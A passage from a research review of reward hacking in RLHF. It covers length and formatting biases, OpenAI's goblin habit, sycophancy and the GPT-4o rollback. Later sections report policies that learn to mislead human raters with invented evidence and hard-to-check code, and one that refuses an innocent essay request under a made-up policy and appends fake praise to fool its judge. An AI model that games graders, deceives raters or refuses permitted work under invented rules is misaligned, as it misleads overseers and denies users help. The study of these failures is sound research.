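The reasoning treats alignment as picking the best item from a list. If the gold rewards of possible answers are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $n$ answers is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log n}$ above average. A dataset of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ answers and, in this model, carries no information about any others. No method can therefore use the data to gain more than about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2M)}$, even if every answer in it suits the prompt. This limit is about 4.5 standard deviations with 10,000 comparisons and about 5.4 with a million. A hundred times as much data raises the limit by only a fifth, and the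 KL divergence worth using from about 10 to 14.5.

To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues repeated the earlier design with newer models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. They varied the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy could reach. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for the square root of $M$ and 57.1% for $M$ itself. Plain $\log M$ explained nearly as much, at 99.0%, but the square root of $\log M$ did significantly better for the larger proxies. The pattern held when they added enough noise to flip about a third of the labels.

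A KL budget should depend on how many comparisons the reward model was trained on. A limit that suits one reward model will be too loose for one trained on far fewer comparisons and slightly too tight for one trained on far more.

The theory explains why gains run out better than it explains why they reverse. The proof that the ceiling is attainable uses a proxy that gives each answer its expected gold reward, given the comparisons. This proxy agrees with the gold reward on average for any policy, so optimising too far is pointless but does no damage. A trained network, however, can be confidently wrong about answers that no comparison covers. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool of 8,192 per prompt instead of training a policy, so they do not show whether the same ceiling holds once training produces text that the starting policy would almost never generate.

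## Exploits of length, formatting and word choice

Most surface-form exploits, which rely on features a program could count, begin in the comparison data. Labelers may prefer long answers, or the answers they picked may happen to contain more bold text. Either way, the reward model learns to score answers with that feature higher. The policy then learns to produce more of it, because adding a list is easier than improving the answer.

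Most of these features have some value. A long answer can hold more information, and a list can be easier to skim. But reward models often give these features too much weight. If developers correct for this by treating length as worthless, the resulting reward model can give good answers lower scores for being long.

### How much of the reward was length

Researchers noticed early on that RLHF makes answers longer, but mostly dismissed this as a side effect of PPO. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the gain in reward came from length alone. They trained Llama-7B models with PPO on three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to general questions. Stack contains technical answers from Stack Exchange, ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains pairs of answers written by a language model and labelled without human judgement. The answer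 labelled "worse" came from a prompt that asked for something unhelpful.

The researchers grouped answers from before and after training by length, in buckets 20 tokens wide, and compared the average reward within each bucket. A gain within a bucket must come mostly from something other than length. The rest of the overall gain comes from the policy writing longer answers.

| Dataset | Average tokens before and after PPO | Pairs where the preferred answer is longer | Correlation of reward with length | Share of reward gain not due to length |
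|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 55.7% | 0.72 | 2.0% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 59.6% | 0.55 | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 63.1% | 0.67 | 27.2% |

On WebGPT, length accounted for 98% of the gain. That figure is somewhat uncertain, because the answers grew so much that few length buckets contained answers from both before and after training. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, length still accounted for 85%. The result on Stack looks better partly because its answers were already near the length limit when training began.

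WebGPT has the weakest preference for length in its data but the strongest in its reward model. A reward model that learned only that the longer answer was preferred 55.7% of the time would score it about 0.23 points higher. But if the model learns little else, that small bonus explains most of the differences between its scores. This seems to be roughly what happened, since the WebGPT reward model correctly predicted 61.5% of held-out choices, not much better than always picking the longer answer. Singhal and colleagues tracked individual pairs through training and found that the reward models gave both answers similar scores in most of them. Where the scores were far apart, the longer answer usually had the higher one, including in pairs the models got wrong.

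The researchers then threw out the reward model and trained policies on length alone. The reward was

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|,$$

where $L$ is a target length. With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, a 156-token answer scores 1 and a 78-token answer scores 0.5, whatever they say. A panel of simulated judges, built on OpenAI models, compared the results with answers from the starting policy. The length-trained policies won 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained on the real reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%.

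Length alone does not explain the judges' preferences. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting policy gave longer text than the length-trained policy (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy lengthened its answers by making them more descriptive. When they removed the penalty, answers on WebGPT and RLCD became even longer, and the win rates dropped to 53% and 51%. Rewarding length therefore improved the answers in some way the judges valued, at least while the penalty was in place.

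Balancing the preference data by length had mixed results. The researchers discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at every size of length difference. This worked well on Stack, where the new policy wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than before training, and beat the ordinary PPO policy 57% of the time. On WebGPT the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD the correlation between reward and length only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. The models were small by today's standards and the reward models were poor, so the exact percentages are mainly of historical interest.

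### A separate output for length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, tried to separate length from quality inside the reward model. Their model has two output layers, called heads, on top of the same network. One gives a quality score $r^Q$ and the other a length score $r^L$. During training on human comparisons the two scores are added together, so the length head can account for the choices that followed length. An extra loss pushes the heads apart:

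$$\left|\rho(r^Q, L)\right| - \rho(r^L, L)$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. Another term keeps the weights of the two heads at right angles. Before reinforcement learning starts, the developers discard the length head, and the policy trains on $r^Q$ alone.

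ODIN cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.45 to −0.03. Accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%, even though people had preferred the longer answer in 66% of them. Chen and colleagues then used ODIN to train policies from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and compared them with policies trained on an ordinary reward model plus a length penalty. They matched the policies by average length so that a judge's preference for long answers would not favour either side. GPT-4 and a panel of eight college students both preferred the ODIN policies.

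ODIN still agreed with people much less often when they preferred the shorter answer: 45.4% of the time, compared with 82.4% when they preferred the longer one. The ordinary reward model agreed with them on 39.3% of the cases where they preferred the shorter answer. Some of ODIN's remaining gap may be legitimate, since longer answers are often better for other reasons. But its loss measures correlation with length across a batch of different prompts, and scores for different prompts have no common zero point. A reward model can therefore show no correlation over the batch and still prefer the longer of two answers to the same question, which is the comparison used in best-of-n. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of length penalties.

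### Bold text, lists and emoji

Length is the easiest feature to measure, but Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested several others in *From Lists to Emojis*. They took answers that contained a feature and removed only that feature, which gave 200 pairs per feature. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the formatted version won, with ties counting as half a win. A grader indifferent to formatting should pick the formatted version about half the time.

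| Grader | Bold | Lists | Emoji | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (LLM judge) | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 |
| Skywork-Critic (LLM judge) | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 77.8 |
| ArmoRM (reward model) | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| FsfairX (reward model) | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 |
| OffsetBias (reward model) | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 |

All five graders favor bold text, but they differ on emoji. FsfairX picks the version without emoji 85% of the time, so a policy trained on it would learn to avoid them. Zhang and colleagues found that people in existing preference data also tend to choose answers with bold text, lists and exclamation marks, though less strongly than GPT-4 does. People showed no such preference for emoji or links, so GPT-4's preference for them looks more like a mistake than an exaggerated human preference.

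These percentages measure how often a response with a given feature scores higher when everything else is equal, and a bonus of a hundredth of a point would be enough to make that happen every time. The bonus harms quality when it is large enough to beat a better answer, which sometimes happens. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, give an example in which FsfairX compares two explanations of why leaves change colour. One is short and correct. The other is longer, uses bold text and mentions a made-up "autumn hormone". FsfairX scores the false one at −3.0312 and the true one at −3.0468. By the Bradley–Terry formula that is only a 50.4% preference, but best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it would pick the false explanation.

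Very little data is enough to create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues removed every answer with lists from a training set, and the resulting reward model preferred lists 51% of the time. They then added pairs of answers that differed only in whether they used a list, with the list version marked as better. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the preference for lists rose to 77.5%. The same amount of data for bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. Real data is unlikely to contain such clean pairs, but a few hundred comparisons with an accidental pattern could plausibly have a similar effect.

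Policies amplified the biases further. Methods that kept scoring fresh answers during training, such as PPO, produced more bold text and lists than DPO trained on a single batch of answers collected beforehand. One round of iterative DPO on 20,000 prompts produced about as much bias as single-batch DPO on 60,000, and later rounds added more. One would expect this if each round lets the policy learn what currently earns high rewards.

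Removing every pair with bold text or lists was a poor remedy because it eliminated 57% of the dataset and lowered accuracy on the harder chat questions of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 71.4% to 64.4%. A two-headed model like ODIN did better after the researchers adjusted its training because bold text is rare. Many training batches contained none, which makes a correlation meaningless, so they grouped the pairs with bold text into the same batches and skipped the extra loss in the others. The preference then fell to about 50% for bold text and 53% for lists, with no loss of accuracy on those chat questions.

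### Current reward models

Developers have known about length bias for years, and some now curate their data to remove it. Fein and colleagues tested whether this works, using school-level maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of about the same length, and a padded correct answer almost three times as long. A good reward model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often with or without the padding.

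None of their five reward models passed. The oldest, based on the DeBERTa network, was biased toward long answers. It did no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths, but usually picked the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had trained them on data curated to remove the preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected. A policy can exploit this bias too, by leaving out steps that a reader needs.

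Fein and colleagues could narrow the gap in either direction without retraining. They averaged the reward model's internal activations over the padded answers, subtracted the average over the concise ones, and so obtained a direction $p$ (scaled to length one) that stands for verbosity. They then removed that component from each new activation $h$ before computing the score:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

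The correction closed most of the gap without reducing accuracy on the concise answers. It also worked for phrases that express uncertainty, but not for sycophancy, which apparently doesn't correspond to a single direction.

Formatting is still a problem too, even for large reward models. RM-Bench, another test, includes an "easy" set in which the better answer is more elaborately styled and a "hard" set in which the worse answer is. Shinoda and colleagues ran it on INF-ORM, an open 70-billion-parameter model that led the RewardBench rankings in December 2025. It scored 92.8% on the easy set and 52.4% on the hard set, barely better than guessing.

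Their own method, CIRM, targets five features: length, number of paragraphs, words repeated from the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. It finds the neurons whose activity rises or falls most closely with each feature and fixes them at their median value, so that they no longer respond to it. This changes less than 2% of the neurons. The gains were modest. On the hard set, one small reward model, GRM, improved from 45.7% to 47.6%, while FsfairX fell slightly, from 49.8% to 49.0%. CIRM's main advantage is that it does little harm. A rival correction, which estimates the usual score at each length and subtracts it, raised FsfairX to 80.1% on the hard set but cut its score on the easy set from 88.4% to 59.6%. This left FsfairX's overall accuracy almost unchanged, at 71.28% compared with 71.33% before.

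*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) reports much larger gains, which are worth reading with that result in mind. It introduces a test, Arena-StyleConflict, made up of 1,000 real comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models. In each comparison, the person preferred the shorter answer, and the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. Five reward models agreed with the person only 32.8% of the time on average, and the worst agreed 20.3% of the time.

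This is good evidence that reward models overlook many cases where people want the plainer answer. It doesn't measure how often the models are wrong overall, because the researchers left out all the cases where people preferred the longer answer, so a rule that always picked the shorter one would score 100%.

BiasReducer changes only the last layer of the reward model, a list of weights $w$ that turns the activations into a score. For each of seven attributes, including length, formatting and confidence, it finds a direction $C$ in which the activations vary with that attribute. It then subtracts some of the weight in that direction:

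$$w' = w - \lambda\, \frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\, C$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the score no longer depends on that direction. The method sets $\lambda$ separately for each attribute and limits how much accuracy on ordinary comparisons may fall, which gives some protection against overcorrection. For a new dataset, it uses the answers and their original scores, without the human choices, to select the attributes that seem to matter most.

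The version that combines several edits raised average accuracy on Arena-StyleConflict from 32.8% to 50.8% and gained 8.3 points on the hard set of RM-Bench. Its effect on a trained policy is more convincing. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO against RM-Mistral-7B, the reward model that had scored 20.3%. With the original reward model, average length grew from 274 words to 331, while quality, as rated by Claude Sonnet 5 on a ten-point scale, barely changed (4.24 to 4.29). With the edited one, length reached 285 words and quality 4.53. For a second policy, Llama-3.2-3B, the edit made answers shorter but no better. Most of the extra length in Qwen's answers therefore seems to have added no quality. However, RM-Mistral-7B was the most biased of the five reward models on their new test, and a better one would leave less to fix.

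### The goblins

In the best-documented case from a deployed product, OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 onwards mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI traced the cause and published it in *Where the goblins came from* on 29 April 2026.

The first sign came in November 2025, when users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI investigated its verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" in a few answers asked for it to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This did not look alarming at the time, because a single "little goblin" in an answer can be charming, as OpenAI remarks, and no evaluation score had dropped.

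Mentions of "goblin" rose again with GPT-5.4, and most came from one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. This personality, "Nerdy", had instructions to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". It produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so mentions per response were about 78 times as common under Nerdy as elsewhere.

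The instructions explained some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training also contributed. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI didn't specify whether the signal came from a reward model or an LLM judge. As in other cases of reward exploitation, the grader overvalued one kind of the playful language it was meant to encourage, and the policy produced more of it.

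Training applied this reward only under the Nerdy instructions, yet as creature words became more common there, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the instructions. Reinforcement learning changes one set of weights, which the model uses with or without the instructions, so a habit rewarded in one setting can appear in others. The habit can also spread through training data, because developers often reuse a model's own answers as examples for later training. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. A later model could therefore pick up the habit by imitation, without training on the reward that started it.

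OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. Although GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them to its Codex prompt. The evidence that the reward caused the habit is strong but not experimental, because OpenAI did not report retraining a model without the reward to see whether the habit disappeared.

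The goblin joke had some value the first time for users who had asked for a playful nerd, but it was mostly noise for someone debugging code. The joke also gets worse with repetition, and a grader that scores one answer at a time can't account for a goblin the same user saw the day before. Each answer could therefore deserve its score even though the habit as a whole annoys people.

### Whether a correction moves the problem

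If a developer stops rewarding length, the policy may exploit another feature instead. With methods that pick the highest-scoring answer, removing the length component strengthens selection for everything else the reward model responds to, including both quality and other exploitable features. Suppose that scores vary for three independent reasons: length, with a variance of 4, and bold text and real quality, with a variance of 1 each. The highest-scoring of 16 answers then gets on average 0.72 points more than a typical answer for its bold text, and 0.72 more for its quality. Removing the length component raises both figures to 1.25.

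GRPO has a similar property because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which shrinks when length no longer contributes to it. The best policy under a fixed KL penalty doesn't have this property if the features are independent, because how common each feature becomes depends only on its own reward and the strength of the penalty. Removing the reward for one feature then doesn't change how common the others are.

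Correcting a reward model for length may lead the policy to exploit other features instead, such as exclamation marks. Shinoda and colleagues used reward models to pick the best and worst of five answers to each prompt and trained Gemma-2-9B on the results. With GRM as the reward model, the trained policy used 0.50 exclamation marks per answer. Adding a length penalty made answers 22% shorter but raised that figure to 0.66, and the other length correction raised it to 0.62. With CIRM, which also corrects for exclamation marks, it was 0.49. The effect is small, and it did not appear with FsfairX as the reward model, where exclamation marks stayed level or fell.

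OffsetBias is a larger example. Its developers fine-tuned FsfairX on data meant to remove several biases, but they did not specifically target formatting. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, OffsetBias had a weaker preference for bold text than FsfairX (77.5% against 95.5%) but a stronger preference for lists (84% against 68.5%).

Length corrections also don't prevent overoptimisation. Rafailov and colleagues added one to DPO, and the win rate still rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, possibly more steeply than without the correction. They also found that length explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models and in models held close to their starting point. Policies with these limits seem to learn the simplest feature first, so a larger or less constrained policy may well depend less on length and more on features that are harder to measure.

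These results don't show that displacement is inevitable. When Liu and colleagues edited several attributes together, verbosity and sycophancy were both lower than with the original reward model, and quality did not drop. But like everyone else, they measured only a few attributes, so they would have missed an exploit that moved to a feature outside their list. For example, "goblin" was on OpenAI's list in November 2025 only because a researcher had happened to notice it.

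## Exploits of agreement, persuasion and false justification

A meaning-level exploit raises an answer's reward through its content, for instance by confirming a user's mistaken belief. Correcting the reward for length and style won't remove the exploit, because the answer can be short, plainly formatted and free of overused words like "goblin".

These exploits are harder to separate from quality than length is. A program can count an answer's words without seeing the question, and an experimenter can pad an answer without changing its claims. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that agreement with the user depends on both the prompt and the answer. "Yes, that's right" is a good answer to one user and a bad one to another, and changing it to "No" also changes whether the answer is true.

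Users are also often right. If 100 prompts each state a belief and 80 of the beliefs are true, a reward model that has learned only to prefer agreement will pick the correct answer 80% of the time. A flat penalty on agreement might fix the other 20 answers but could make the 80 correct ones wrong. To do better, the reward model has to distinguish true beliefs from false ones. This may be why Fein and colleagues' correction worked for length but not for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

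Checking labelers against each other doesn't help much either, because labelers who work under the same conditions may share the same bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* warns that quality control based on agreement won't remove this bias. For example, if every labeler is in a hurry and picks the reassuring answer, agreement will be high.

### What the preference data rewarded

Much of the work on sycophancy starts from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to have written it. They also repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a poem, even though they could name the right poet when asked. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

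To test whether human feedback encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a logistic regression predicted the human choice from those features. The regression was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one.

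The bias was small. No single feature changed an answer's probability of winning by more than about six percentage points, and truthful answers were also more likely to win. But a 56% preference corresponds to a reward difference of 0.24 under the Bradley–Terry formula, and with a KL penalty of strength $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy would multiply the odds of an answer with that feature by about 11.

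Optimising against a reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues used the reward model behind Claude 2 to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model. Choosing from more answers made the selected answer less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, biased feedback and repetition of users' mistakes both became more common. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so the reward model can't have been its only source.

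The reward model selected less sycophantic answers when the researchers put a request for truthful answers before each conversation that it scored. It could apparently identify the more truthful answer, but ordinarily gave truth too little weight.

The researchers also gave the reward model 266 common misconceptions, each with a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. It preferred this answer to a brief correction 95% of the time. That figure exaggerates the problem, because the brief corrections explained nothing and the model may have been rewarding explanation rather than agreement. Against corrections that explained why the user was wrong, it usually preferred the truthful answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic one 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers made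 the test deliberately tough by picking each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096 attempts.

### Why optimisation can push either way

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes a policy more sycophantic. Take a prompt that states a false belief, and divide the starting policy's answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. The best policy under a KL penalty agrees more often than the starting policy exactly when

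$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{agrees}\right] > \mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{corrects}\right],$$

where $r$ is the reward and both averages are over the starting policy's answers. Under weak optimisation (large $\beta$), this amounts to comparing the average rewards of the two groups. Under strong optimisation, a few very high scores can decide the result.

For example, suppose that half of the starting policy's answers agree with the user. All the corrections score 1.0. Of the agreeing answers, 90% score 0.5, and the other 10%, which are especially charming, score 3.0. The agreeing answers average 0.75, so weak optimisation reduces agreement slightly, to 49.5% at $\beta = 10$. But stronger optimisation raises agreement to 56% at $\beta = 1$ and 85% at $\beta = 0.5$. A developer who tested only weak optimisation would conclude that this reward model discourages sycophancy.

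Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in average reward to the labelers. The gap depends on the average log-odds that labelers prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. This average can favour one kind of answer even when labelers prefer the other in most pairs. If labelers prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds is about −0.09, so the reward model favours correction on average. This result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can fit the labelers' preferences exactly.

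The researchers then measured the gap in public reward models. For each prompt with a false belief, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. Best-of-n sampling made answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. This probably explains much of the mixed result from 2023, since the overall effect depends on a test's mix of prompts.

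They also derived the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. It subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of every agreeing answer, which is 0.88 points in the example above at $\beta = 0.5$. The correction needs a detector that recognises both explicit and implied agreement, and a policy could also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction in training.

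### Which stage of training is responsible

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) checked whether models are sycophantic before they train on preference data. If they are, that data cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers tested 13 versions of open models, from the base model to the released one. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B", and recorded the probability of each answer.

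Counting changed answers can mislead, because a model changes its answer only if the user's claim outweighs the model's confidence. If a claim moves the log-odds by 2 towards the wrong answer, a model whose right answer leads by 1 will switch but one whose right answer leads by 5 will not, although the claim influenced both equally. Post-training made every model more confident, so released models often changed fewer answers in this test while giving the user's claim no less weight.

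The base models already deferred to claims in the question. They also ranked sources much as the released models did, for instance giving a professor more weight than a stranger who is usually wrong. In 196 of 200 such comparisons, the base and released models gave more weight to the same source.

The results were different when the researchers challenged a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models they could test mostly kept their answers. Released models dropped more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly and 6–52% of those they held most firmly. When the reply named a wrong alternative, the trained models adopted it 61–100% of the time, compared with 12–52% when the original question included the same claim.

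This habit had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and before any preference training. Preference training then reduced it in the Tülu 3 models and increased it in the OLMo 2 models. That fits Shapira and colleagues' analysis, in which the direction of the change depends on the reward. Human preferences may still have contributed to the habit before preference training, since the example answers could come from models trained on preferences.

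The evidence is not settled. Yao and colleagues cite work by Blank and colleagues in which models' tendency to back down grew mainly during preference training, and work by Genadi and colleagues in which small base models gave in about half the time. The main tests by Yao and colleagues used models of seven or eight billion parameters that answered with a single letter, without reasoning first. Still, it is hard to argue that preference training creates sycophancy from nothing, so only the increase that the reward produces counts as an exploit.

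### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known case from a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changes to memory, and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

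A weighted sum shows how this can happen. In an invented example, a flattering answer loses 1.0 points on the main reward and gains 1.5 on user ratings. If user ratings make up 10% of the weight, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.75 points. At 40% it has no net effect, and above 40% it raises the total. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights or an experiment that removed one change at a time, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

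Thumbs-up data may be especially prone to this bias. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards become more sycophantic when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers, as ChatGPT users do, because that person may share the misconception in the prompt. Nobody had asked these users to judge long-term effects, and in its first note, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

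OpenAI's checks failed partly because they resembled the reward. A small group of users tried the new model before release and seemed to like it, but OpenAI measures such trials with thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that has learned to please users will do well on all of these. The automated evaluations also looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good.

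### Misleading the rater

Users in the GPT-4o trial could have noticed the flattery, but *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied errors that raters miss even when they are paid to look for them.

The study used two tasks with known correct answers. In QuALITY, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picked one of two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The raters were 35 people hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. In APPS, the model wrote a Python program, and ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. Raters earned more for correct judgements.

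The researchers used PPO to train two small models, Llama-2-7B to answer questions and DeepSeek-Coder-7B to write programs. For questions, they tried two reward models, one based on human judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programs, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, to imitate how the students checked programs in a pilot study.

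| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

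Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, raters did worse than chance. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort does not explain their mistakes.

Both the original and the trained question-answering models invented evidence, but the trained one did it more convincingly. For a question about open-access journals, it produced quotations full of statistics, and a rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Its arguments for wrong answers were also more consistent, whereas the original model sometimes switched from defending one choice to defending the other.

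The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so the students relied more on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. But the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote, while the original model's program failed the first one.

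Wen and colleagues' policies fooled people as well as the reward model. By contrast, if a policy learns to write pages of semicolons, the first person to read its output will notice, and the developers can stop the run. Wen and colleagues' policies never saw the raters' judgements during training. They learned to satisfy an imitation of human judgement, and this also misled people because the imitation had the same weaknesses. A control experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

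The human ratings rose along with the proxy reward, so the researchers could detect the problem only because they knew the correct answers independently. The short time limits probably made the raters easier to fool, and Wen and colleagues did not test how much extra time or expertise would help. But developers often train on quick judgements by non-experts.

### Inventing a rule and praising the refusal

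Language models can still exploit an LLM judge that replaces human raters, even though the judge doesn't have the raters' time limit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Meta and Yale, compared judges that score immediately with judges that reason first.

The design follows Gao and colleagues' study of overoptimisation. A large open model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the gold judge and scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models as judges to reproduce those scores, and also trained some of them to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. On a fixed set of answers, the two kinds of judge agreed with the gold judge about equally well. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning had an agreement score of 87.8, and a four-billion-parameter reasoning judge had 85.9.

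Training policies against them gave very different results. Policies trained against the non-reasoning judges showed the familiar pattern of overoptimisation. The training judge's scores climbed, mostly to the maximum of 9, while the gold judge's scores rose and then fell. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but did not prevent it. Neither did a KL penalty, or giving the largest judge a rubric written by the gold judge.

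With the reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster. From the curves alone, reasoning appeared to have solved the problem.

The researchers inspected about 100 responses from a model trained from Llama-3.1-8B and found that it consistently refused requests and then added text justifying the refusal. One prompt asked for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful. The model replied that platform policy did not allow it to write text. After a line marking the end of the response, it added a comment, written as if by somebody else, that the response had correctly refused and given a clear reason. It then made up a policy that banned essays, personal development plans and questions about which habits to change, and finished by repeating that the refusal was right.

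The trick changes what the judge counts as a good answer. Refusing an innocent request normally scores low, but refusing a forbidden one can score high, and the invented rule makes the request look forbidden. The fake ending helps because the judge receives everything as text and may not attribute the praise to the policy. The researchers had already warned about such tricks in the judge's prompt after seeing similar outputs in preliminary runs. They then rewrote the prompt to target this exact pattern and added system-level rules, but the trick still worked on gpt-oss-120b.

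The Llama policy also did well with a different judge on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. It won 89.6% of these comparisons, slightly behind OpenAI's o3 (92.4%) and ahead of DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%). On the benchmark's "hard prompts", it won only 39.1%.

Another Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compares two answers, had win rates of 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. Its main tactic was to add requirements to the user's request, which its own answer met but the rival answer might not. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the added requirements as part of the original request.

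Reasoning alone did not produce this outcome. Policies trained against reasoning judges that had not seen the gold judge's reasoning showed ordinary overoptimisation. Judges that imitated very short reasoning, averaging 43 tokens, also led to more overoptimisation than judges that reasoned at greater length. A plausible explanation is that a judge trained to reason like the gold judge also acquires its weaknesses, so an exploit that works on one works on the other. This can't be the full explanation, because the exploit also worked on GPT-4.1. Exploits varied in effectiveness, and policies trained from Qwen models did less well on Arena-Hard-V2.

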